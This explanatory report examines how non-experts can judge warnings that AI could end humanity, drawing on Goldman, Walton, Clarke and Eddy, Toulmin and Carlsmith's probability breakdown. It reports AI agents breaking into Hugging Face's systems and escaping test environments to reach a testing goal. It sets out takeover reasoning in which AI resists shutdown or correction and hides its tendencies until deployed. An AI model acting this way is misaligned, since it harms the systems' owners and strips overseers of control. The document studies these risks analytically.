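# Judging public warnings about AI and human extinction: what makes a warning well argued and a speaker credible

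## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and why are they doubted?

Since 2014, philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and technology executives have said in public that artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently unable to control their future. Others, some just as well qualified, call these warnings hype, marketing or a grift, meaning a way to gain money, status or influence from a claim the speaker does not believe or does not care to check. Most people who hear the warnings cannot settle the technical question, so they have to judge the speakers and their arguments.

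On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Coxon was not senior. He had spent about four months at Anthropic after a much longer stretch at OpenAI, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* later reported, though some early coverage said he had been at Anthropic for three years. A colleague's reply probably made his posts harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was still working there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. (NDTV printed the exchange at length.)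 Sceptics already argued that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had denied in advance that his posts were a marketing stunt.

### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but can never again overrule their machines. In this report, a warner is someone who says publicly that AI carries a serious existential risk, and a sceptic is someone who says publicly that this risk is negligible, unsupported or misdescribed.

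Most people who give these warnings fear superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, rather than the chatbots now on sale. Hubinger wrote in the same reply that he thinks the risk from present models is low.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newsletter Big Technology, they did so in pursuit of a testing goal. Many people who warn about AI extinction treat the episode as a small example of misalignment, while some sceptics see only bad engineering.

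Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next. Coxon told the news agency AFP that it could compress decades of AI research into months, in an interview The Standard published as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Some people in the industry think the process has begun and others think it is about a year away, while Big Technology's writer calls it a research goal that is not inevitable.

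People who warn that AI could end humanity usually describe a sequence in which companies automate AI research, the research speeds up, a superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to align it, and humans turn out to be in its way. A person can accept some of these steps and reject others.

P(doom) is insider slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Most of these figures aren't comparable, because they cover different events over different periods. Nolan gives no date for Amodei's, while Hubinger's covers the death of all humans within ten years. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for danger, published an open letter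 to his loved ones. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) put his figure in its headline, but Kumar (2026), in *कोविड से भी भयावह हो सकता है 2027!*, a report in Hindi, makes clear that Jurkovic was talking about extinction or a loss of human control, and only if nobody slows AI development.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2026

The fear of artificial beings that turn on their makers is older than computers. A sceptical essay in the British magazine *Prospect* traced it to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity.

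In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known non-fiction book to warn that AI could end humanity. That autumn Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Later that year, he and Musk helped found OpenAI.

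The next cluster of warnings came in 2023. That spring an open letter asked for a six-month halt to research on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but no halt followed. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the technology, left Google to talk more freely about AI's dangers. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it, including Hinton and Altman, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called it a "coming out" for people who had previously voiced such worries only in private.

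Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is also its thesis.

In July 2026 employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The same summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon resigned on 8 September. Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that if a slowdown gave even an extra year or two for work on alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The Associated Press observed in *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), an explainer published by SecurityWeek,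 that argument over the plausibility of the doomsday scenarios intensified after several executives endorsed slowing down.

Two days after Coxon's posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings would word the risk that either company might end civilisation. In a share prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

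A long list of risks in an IPO filing proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to sell shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Human extinction is not usually among them, though. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Jurkovic's letter followed a week later, at Thanksgiving.

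The Prospect essayist complained that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new. That is true of their core claim, which Bostrom's readers had met twelve years earlier. The claim has changed less than the range of people making it. In 2014 the famous ones were a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur who made cars and rockets. By late 2026 a leading AI company was giving the warning to its own shareholders.

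### Four kinds of warner

**Company heads** such as Amodei, Altman and Musk see systems that the public has not seen, and they control what their firms do next. They also have the most money at stake. Anthropic's seven founders together owned nearly 500 million shares before the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic AI risks' ahead of $100b IPO*. At the offer price of $83, given in WPXI's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, those shares were worth roughly $40 billion. A stake that large could give a speaker a reason to describe the product as nearly omnipotent, or a reason to avoid any talk that leads governments to call a halt, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

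**Current and former employees** know the laboratories from the inside, though each knows only a part. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, while Hubinger works on alignment. Employees who give warnings while still in their jobs risk their standing with their employer. Those who leave may give up money, but may then find an audience. Two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, replied to Coxon in agreement.

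**Academics** who give this warning include Bostrom, Hawking, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, led by Hinton and Bengio but not including LeCun, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. They asked for containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, for a registry of security incidents, and for the most advanced models to start out cut off from outside networks. A scientist could want all of that and still think the extinction talk absurd, so signing is not necessarily a warning about extinction.

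**Campaigners** work to change policy or public opinion. They include Yudkowsky, Soares and Hendrycks, as well as the protesters who stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on models that can build their own successors. A coalition of advocacy groups has gone to court, alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Campaigners seldom profit from AI sales, but their organisations depend on attention and donations, both of which increase with alarm.

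These groups overlap. Hinton is an academic and a former Google employee. Coxon now plans to work for a non-profit. Jurkovic, who works at an outside testing organisation, doesn't fit neatly into any group. Sorting speakers this way is useful because each position brings its own knowledge and temptations. The same is true of sceptics, who also include academics, campaigners and people who sell AI.

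### Three charges against them

Sceptics tend to lump their doubts together, so "it's hype" may mean any of several complaints. There are three main ones.

One objection is that the people who give these warnings do not mean them. When the one-sentence statement came out in 2023, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". If Baker could prove this, the signatures would no longer be evidence of what the signatories believe, but AI would be just as dangerous.

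Some sceptics doubt that the people issuing warnings know how large the risk is. Big Technology's writer accepts that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity, but argues that the risk is "completely unquantifiable" and that their percentages are guesswork presented as mathematics. The Prospect essayist also questions their competence, objecting to the assumption that the people who build a technology must know best what it will do to the world. This objection is serious, but sceptics don't always accept that if the risk can't be quantified, nobody can say it is close to zero.

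*The argument is bad.* LeCun holds that the recent break-ins reflect engineering failures, not existential danger. If he is right, a warner cannot use them to argue that AI could lead to catastrophe, however honest or learned the warner is. The Prospect essayist instead attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence, the human-level ability that the companies say they are pursuing. The essayist argues that in practice the term covers only tasks that someone can measure and sell, so it is meaningless as a description of human intelligence. A warner has to answer both objections with reasoning. The essayist also discusses *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.* and *Terminator* at length. That history may help explain why audiences readily believe in killer machines, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could build one.

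Many sceptics add that extinction talk distracts from harms that are already here. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns against regulating around "a future fantasy". That objection assumes the risk isn't real. If the risk were above 10% within a decade, attention to it would hardly be a distraction, so the objection depends on one of the other three objections.

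Even careful critics switch between the charges. On the day of the 2023 statement, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff published an essay calling such warnings "a form of bluffing", which accuses the speakers of bad faith. But he then told Popular Science in an email that most of the signatories "mean well".

The Hugging Face attack shows why the charge that a speaker is self-interested should be kept separate from the charge that the speaker is wrong. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its announcement was received when it said that its own agents had carried out the attack. Still, a reader who dismissed the announcement as an advertisement for frighteningly capable software would have been wrong. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

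A credible speaker can also make a poor argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a prominent voice on AI safety, has relevant expertise, and sceptics rarely accuse him of selling anything. Yet the Prospect essayist quotes him answering the jibe that AI is glorified auto-complete by saying that humans, when they speak, "are just next-word predictors too!" This may have been a quip, and one weak reply doesn't discredit the rest of his case. But the argument is poor despite his sincerity and command of computer science, because it rests on a claim about human speech that linguists and cognitive scientists would dispute.

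## How can a non-expert judge experts who disagree?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could end humanity, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, doesn't. Someone who knows no machine learning can't check their reasoning or use their qualifications to choose between them. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem, the question of how a non-expert can justifiably trust one expert over another.

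In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man who pretends to be one. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out the problem in the form most later writers use. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson who relies on an expert trusts blindly, but Goldman thought this too bleak. He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether laypeople can make similar checks on people who claim expert knowledge.

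### Goldman's five sources of evidence

He found five places where a novice could look:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, which includes degrees and professional posts
- interests and biases that could distort what they say
- their track records

Goldman thought a novice would find it hard to use the experts' arguments to judge between them. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and a novice can't check it from their own knowledge, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and a novice may be able to check it. The claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is exoteric by now, since both companies have confirmed it. The claim that the break-in shows how a superintelligence would behave is esoteric, even though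 anyone can understand it, because checking it requires knowing how training shapes an AI system's goals, and specialists dispute that. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, and even a novice who accepted all of them would struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

Goldman separates two ways an argument can justify belief. In direct justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and accepts it for that reason. In indirect justification, the listener watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. Suppose one expert has an apparent rebuttal for every point her opponent makes, while he never answers hers. A novice can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct. But the best explanation of the pattern may be that she knows more, and a person who knows more is more likely to be right.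 Both inferences can fail. Even when they hold, the novice has evidence only of the speaker's competence and hasn't assessed the argument itself.

Goldman gives little weight to quick, smooth answers. An expert who replies at once may have met the objection before and thought it through, but skilled debaters and coached witnesses can also sound well informed without being so. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts. Stuart Russell's retort that humans are next-word predictors too is a weak argument, but it would do well if judged on polish.

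Many novices never see a debate. They get an expert's conclusion from a news report, with the reasoning shortened or missing, so they have to rely on the other four sources.

Agreement among experts helps a non-expert only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman proves that a follower who would agree with his leader whether the leader was right or wrong adds no evidence. He treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that someone knows machine learning, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast what governments and companies will do with it. A whole profession can also have impressive credentials and know less than it claims, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued about mental health professionals in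 a book Goldman cites.

Evidence of bias is most useful when it is lopsided. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, none against the rival, and nothing else to go on, Goldman says the novice should trust the rival more. The biased expert need not be lying, since interests can also distort sincere opinions, and Goldman points to research on industry-funded drug studies. In the AI dispute the evidence is seldom lopsided, because company heads who warn and company heads who reassure both have money at stake. Biases shared by a whole research community are even harder to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds might habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, which could be as true of people who build AI as of people who study its risks.

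Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A novice who can't judge a prediction when an expert makes it may be able to check it later, as anyone can check a predicted eclipse on the day. When an expert is repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers, luck stops being a good explanation. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom that expert trained or vouches for. But novices seldom know the records of the experts they are judging, and Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

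### Walton's six questions

Goldman lists where a novice might find evidence. In his 1997 book *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, held that "an expert says so" is a reasonable but provisional argument. It carries weight until someone asks a critical question that can't be answered. Walton proposed six such questions, and the table applies them to Evan Hubinger's claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

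| Walton's question | Hubinger's claim |
|---|---|
| How credible is this person as an expert? | He leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. |
| Is the claim within the person's field? | Partly. Whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence is his subject. Whether someone will build one within ten years also depends on money and politics. |
| What exactly did the person assert? | A chance above 10%, over ten years, of everyone dying. He called the risk from present models low. |
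| Is the person trustworthy? | His employer has money at stake in how people see AI. He also sided in public with a colleague who had just attacked that employer. |
| Do other experts agree? | Hinton and Bengio also warn of extinction. LeCun rejects the idea. |
| What evidence supports the claim? | The percentage alone gives none. He would have to show how he arrived at it. |

The claim does well on credibility and is specific enough to discuss, but it is weaker on field and evidence. Hubinger's position is a good reason to believe him when he says that alignment is unsolved, but a much weaker reason to accept his figure. LeCun has the same problem, because his expertise covers how AI systems learn, and a confident statement that nobody will build a dangerous one goes beyond that. The questions don't settle who is right, but they help a listener decide what to ask next.

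### The Cassandra Coefficient

Walton's questions apply to experts of any kind, but Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy built a test specifically for predictions of disaster in *Warnings* (2017). Both had worked on the White House National Security Council, Clarke as chief adviser on terrorism. They call a person whose accurate warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess who could foresee disasters but persuade nobody. They studied seven past cases, including the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear meltdowns and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and looked for what the people who saw them coming had in common.

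They turned those common features into a score, the Cassandra Coefficient. It has 24 factors, and the analyst rates each one high, medium, low or absent, according to a summary of the book on IBM's security blog. The factors fall into four groups:

- The warning: is the predicted event unprecedented, outlandish, or too big to take in?
- The decision makers: does anyone clearly have the job of responding, and can they follow the evidence?
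- The predictor: is this person a proven expert who works from data?
- The critics: do they find fault with the data, or just reject the warning? Is someone paying them?

In a review of the book, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, Garber (2017) notes that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for combining the ratings. They rely on the analyst's judgement.

Clarke told Big Think, a website that publishes interviews with experts, that the predictor matters most. A likely Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who usually runs the programme that collects the data and who feels personally obliged to speak up. Cassandras usually have not predicted a disaster before, which rules out people who announce a new one every year. Clarke said in a 2017 talk, covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved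 wrong.

Clarke and Eddy use the term "initial occurrence syndrome" for the habit of dismissing a predicted event because nothing like it has happened before. Clarke gave Big Think the example of Robert Ford, the American ambassador in Damascus, who warned that terrorists would seize a large territory with major cities in it. Officials in Washington thought he was exaggerating, because no terrorist group had ever done that, but the Islamic State group later did. The term is useful because some replies to AI warnings make the same mistake. But identifying the mistake doesn't support the warnings themselves, because events that never happen have no precedent either.

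The second half of *Warnings* applies the method to seven warnings that were current in 2017, including one about AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as its possible Cassandra. *Warnings* says that it endorses none of the seven. Clarke was less cautious in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article for his old university's magazine, The Penn Gazette. There he described the experts society was failing to heed as "very likely to be right".

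Yudkowsky is an awkward fit for the template. He does seem to feel responsible. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence and soon changed his mind. He has also kept warning of one disaster instead of finding a new one each year. But experts disagree about his standing, and he has no equivalent of the storm-surge models that the New Orleans Cassandra, Ivor van Heerden, worked from, since there is no superintelligence to measure. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) describes an April Fool's Day post from 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". This tone could count for or against him, because Clarke expects people to grow more strident when nobody listens to them, but cranks grow strident too.

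The Coefficient's biggest weakness is how Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases. They started from disasters and worked back to someone who had predicted each one, so every warner in the sample was right. The sample can show that accurate warners are often data-driven experts with difficult personalities, but not how often such experts are wrong. Without that number, a high score is nearly impossible to interpret.

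The chance that a high-scoring warner is right depends heavily on how often mistaken warners also score high. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1,000 people issue warnings, seven are right, and all seven score high. If one in ten of the mistaken warners also scores high, there will be about 99 false alarms among the high scores, and a high-scoring warner will have roughly a 7% chance of being right. If only one in a hundred does, the chance rises to about 40%. Clarke and Eddy give no measured rate, so nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth.

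Clarke and Eddy admit that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blog post by a professional stock picker, says that their book gives a little space to failed warnings, such as the predictions of mass famine from the 1970s on. The blogger was unimpressed by the chapter on an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, because thousands of equally competent people are always warning about some company. He then tried the Coefficient on the Madoff case. The warner scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, and he concluded that by this method he would have given a true warning fairly low priority. He expected Clarke and Eddy to dispute his ratings. If careful readers can't agree on the scores even for a case in the book, the method is unlikely to settle an argument about AI.

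The blogger also found a mistake in the book's AI chapter. It claims that nearly every relevant scientist expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, within seventy years. He says that fewer than half do, and suspects that the authors confused this with human-level AI. If he is right, two experienced analysts using their own method misreported what the experts believed.

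Another problem is that many of the score's factors concern only whether people will ignore a warning. Clarke and Eddy designed the score to pick out warnings that are likely to be both accurate and ignored. If responsibility for flood defences is spread across several agencies, a warning about the levees may well be ignored, but that doesn't make the levees weaker.

The test for critics can also mislead. Clarke is impressed when critics can't fault a warner's data, but a good objection to an inference from the data is just as damaging as an error in the data. LeCun, for example, objects to what people infer from the Hugging Face break-in, though he doesn't dispute that it happened.

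### Can an outsider judge at all?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) thinks that checklists like these fail where people most need them. He accepts that Goldman's five sources are real signs of expertise and that people use them all the time. But he argues that in a long-running dispute, using them well requires the expertise that novices lack.

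He works through the sources in turn. Well-prepared debaters will outshine real experts who debate badly. Agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough, but scientists rightly rely on one another's data and theories, and only someone inside the field can say how much reliance is too much. An outsider therefore can't assess a dissenter's charge of groupthink. An outsider who asks other experts to rate the rivals must then decide which raters to trust. Both sides accuse each other of having a financial interest, as when climate sceptics say that climate scientists need grants. Track records are often disputed too. Experts still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easier things to count.

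Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question outside their own field. A virologist may know how a virus evolves and still be a poor judge of whether a lockdown is worth its economic cost. Philosophers generally treat such judgements as unreliable. A novice who decides which of two experts is right is also judging a question outside their expertise, and has less training than the trespasser.

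Levy argues that in practice people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor who works at one. A climate sceptic also checks credentials, but starts by trusting different institutions. The sceptic's mistake is in that initial trust, so using Goldman's list more carefully wouldn't correct it. Levy would rather improve the environment in which people form beliefs, for example by helping reliable news sources reach more people.

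The AI dispute is hard to judge even for someone who trusts leading universities, because there are distinguished professors from those universities on both sides.

Other philosophers are more hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that citizens can use a simple web search to rank experts by their standing in a field, and that many people fail to do so because of partisan division. In 2020, Johnny Brennan suggested that people could learn to notice how they choose whom to trust. A reviewer of Levy's paper proposed looking at lineage, because real experts belong to long lines of teachers and students who cite one another. Levy answered that this exposes cranks but not skilled imitators, who can recruit people with real credentials. Neither Anderson's ranking nor the reviewer's test would separate Hinton from LeCun, so Levy's argument seems stronger when applied to their dispute.

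He does concede that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the novice can build on whatever both sides accept. He also concedes that reminders to check credentials and funding are sometimes useful. A novice can therefore rule out experts who are unqualified or have been paid for their views, and see what the rest disagree about. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all pass those checks, the novice has no good reason to regard the danger as either proven or negligible.

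Goldman's argument from track records is also stronger than Levy allows. Levy replies that when a track record is easy to judge, people have usually judged it already and the dispute is over. That may be true of disputes that have run for decades on much the same evidence, but new evidence about AI keeps appearing. In 2014 nobody could check whether AI agents would one day break into a company's systems to reach a testing goal, and by the end of August 2026 anyone could. A novice who had recorded who expected such things and who ruled them out would have learned something about both groups. Nobody would be left after extinction to check who had predicted it, so a speaker's track record can cover only the earlier steps, and only if the speaker said in advance what they would be.

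## What must a warning say before it can be checked?

A non-expert who wants to judge the argument, and not only the person making it, needs an argument to look at. "AI could kill us all" isn't one yet. It gives no reason, and nothing that happens next year could show it to be wrong. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described what people have to add to a claim before anyone can usefully dispute it. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a summary from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines his six parts in a line each. An argument built on the Hugging Face break-in would fill them like this:

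- Claim: advanced AI systems will resist human control.
- Data: OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to reach a testing goal.
- Warrant, the reason the data support the claim: a system that breaks rules for a small goal will break them for a large one.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: experiments on how training shapes the goals that AI systems pursue.
- Qualifier, the strength of the conclusion: "probably", or a percentage.
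- Rebuttal, the circumstances in which the warrant fails: perhaps the agents broke in only because someone set up the test badly.

LeCun accepts the data here and rejects the warrant, so more proof that the attack happened wouldn't move him.

P(doom) figures are qualifiers. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, from the French language research laboratory ICAR, treats a qualifier as a sign of real objections rather than a hedge to save face. A warner who puts the risk at 10% should be able to say what goes right in the other 90% of cases, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% should be able to say what makes the danger so remote.

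### Six things to ask for

For a prediction of catastrophe, Toulmin's parts turn into six things that the speaker should state.

| What to ask for | Toulmin's part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Claim | The speaker can retreat from extinction to some lesser harm when challenged. |
| The mechanism, meaning the process that does the harm | Warrant | Nobody can tell which facts are relevant. |
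| The causal path from present systems to the outcome | A warrant for each step | Listeners have to accept or reject the whole story at once. |
| The timeline | Claim | The prediction can never fail, because it is never due. |
| The evidence for each step | Data and backing | Good evidence for one step can pass for evidence for all of them. |
| What would count against it | Rebuttal | The speaker can treat any event as confirmation. |

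A warning must say which outcome it means, and people on both sides of the debate fail to do this clearly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably in a 2023 article. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. A disaster that killed a million people would be terrible but not existential, and evidence that AI could cause one is not yet evidence that AI could kill everybody.

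Sceptics' claims need the same six things. "The engineers will fix it" is also a prediction, with a mechanism (people notice faults and correct them) and a series of steps that could fail. A warning can include all six and still be false, but including them makes it possible to find out where it is wrong.

### Three ways it could happen

Most warnings rely on one of three mechanisms, and a listener has to know which, because the evidence for one often has little to do with the others.

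**Takeover by misaligned systems** is the mechanism that gets the most attention in the academic literature. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that this included his food.
2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system that someone has switched off can't achieve anything, so it has a reason to stay on, and more resources are nearly always useful. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
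3. AI systems become far more capable than people, possibly through recursive self-improvement.
4. People notice that a system isn't doing what they meant, and try to shut it down or change its goals. The system resists, because either would stop it from reaching the goal it has.
5. It is better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses, so it wins.

None of these steps requires the system to hate anyone. In the second step, the system goes from being faulty to working against people. A sceptic can reasonably question that step, because a system could have a reason to seek power and still not seek it, just as many people who could use more power don't pursue it.

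**Catastrophic misuse** does not require misalignment, because people could use an obedient system to cause the harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might produce pathogens that spread more easily or resist treatment. Chatbots could then give untrained people expert knowledge, while the falling price of made-to-order DNA lets small groups act on it. The steps after design need the most support. Someone has to make and release the agent, and it must then kill not just millions of people but everyone, or do enough damage that civilisation never recovers.

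**Gradual loss of human control** happens through many steps that might each look sensible to the person taking them, with no villain and no moment of takeover. Companies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and faster, and competitors who keep people in charge fall behind. Armies and governments do the same for similar reasons. Over the years, people lose the skills to do this work and the bargaining power that came from being needed for it. By the time they want the decisions back, they can't run anything without the AI systems. This mechanism is the hardest to check because no single event would show that it had happened. Anyone who warns of it should therefore name something measurable, such as how often people still overrule an AI system's decisions and whether they could cope if they switched it off.

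### Carlsmith's calculation

The most useful attempt to write out a whole causal path is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It covers only misaligned takeover, so it leaves out, for instance, cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong humans. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking distinguishes this danger from an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

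His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help them. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

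| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
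| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and said he would add a point or two for routes that don't fit all the premises.

Readers are most likely to disagree with him about the third and fifth premises. If one reader accepts his other four numbers but raises these two from 40% to 80%, the product becomes about 21%. If another lowers both to 10%, it becomes 0.3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 64, even though they agree on the other four premises. A reader who is now certain of the first premise, and keeps the rest of his numbers, gets only about 8%. Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't settle much unless it also changes what people should expect about the later steps.

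Carlsmith gives reasons that someone could investigate. On the third premise, he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any conditions, but its makers only need it to behave in the conditions it meets. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could hide its tendencies until it is in use, but that is a fairly specific behaviour and people will be looking for it. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale falls far short of ending human control. Governments might respond to early disasters with bans and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power. But he also expects careless developers to continue and others to follow for fear of losing out.

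He acknowledged that his numbers were very uncertain. When he put in low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of his friends and colleagues already feared AI. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note falls short of the standard he had set the year before, because it gives only the new total and readers can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

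Carlsmith's 2021 report uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and its fifth premise could come true with everyone still alive. Swoboda and colleagues are therefore wrong about this report when they complain that Carlsmith never defines existential risk and that his scenarios end in extinction.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing the most good, made a different complaint. Commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the reader observed that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". This is a fair point to put to anyone with a low estimate, because a small number can look modest even when it is a strong claim about how well things will go.

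Other writers can use the same structure to organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and adds the claim, which he didn't list separately, that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A novice could ask about this claim without having a view on whether humanity will survive.

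### The trouble with detail

Asking for a causal path can make a warning seem more probable than it is, because people often find a story more believable when it has more steps. Each added step makes the story less probable, since more things have to happen.

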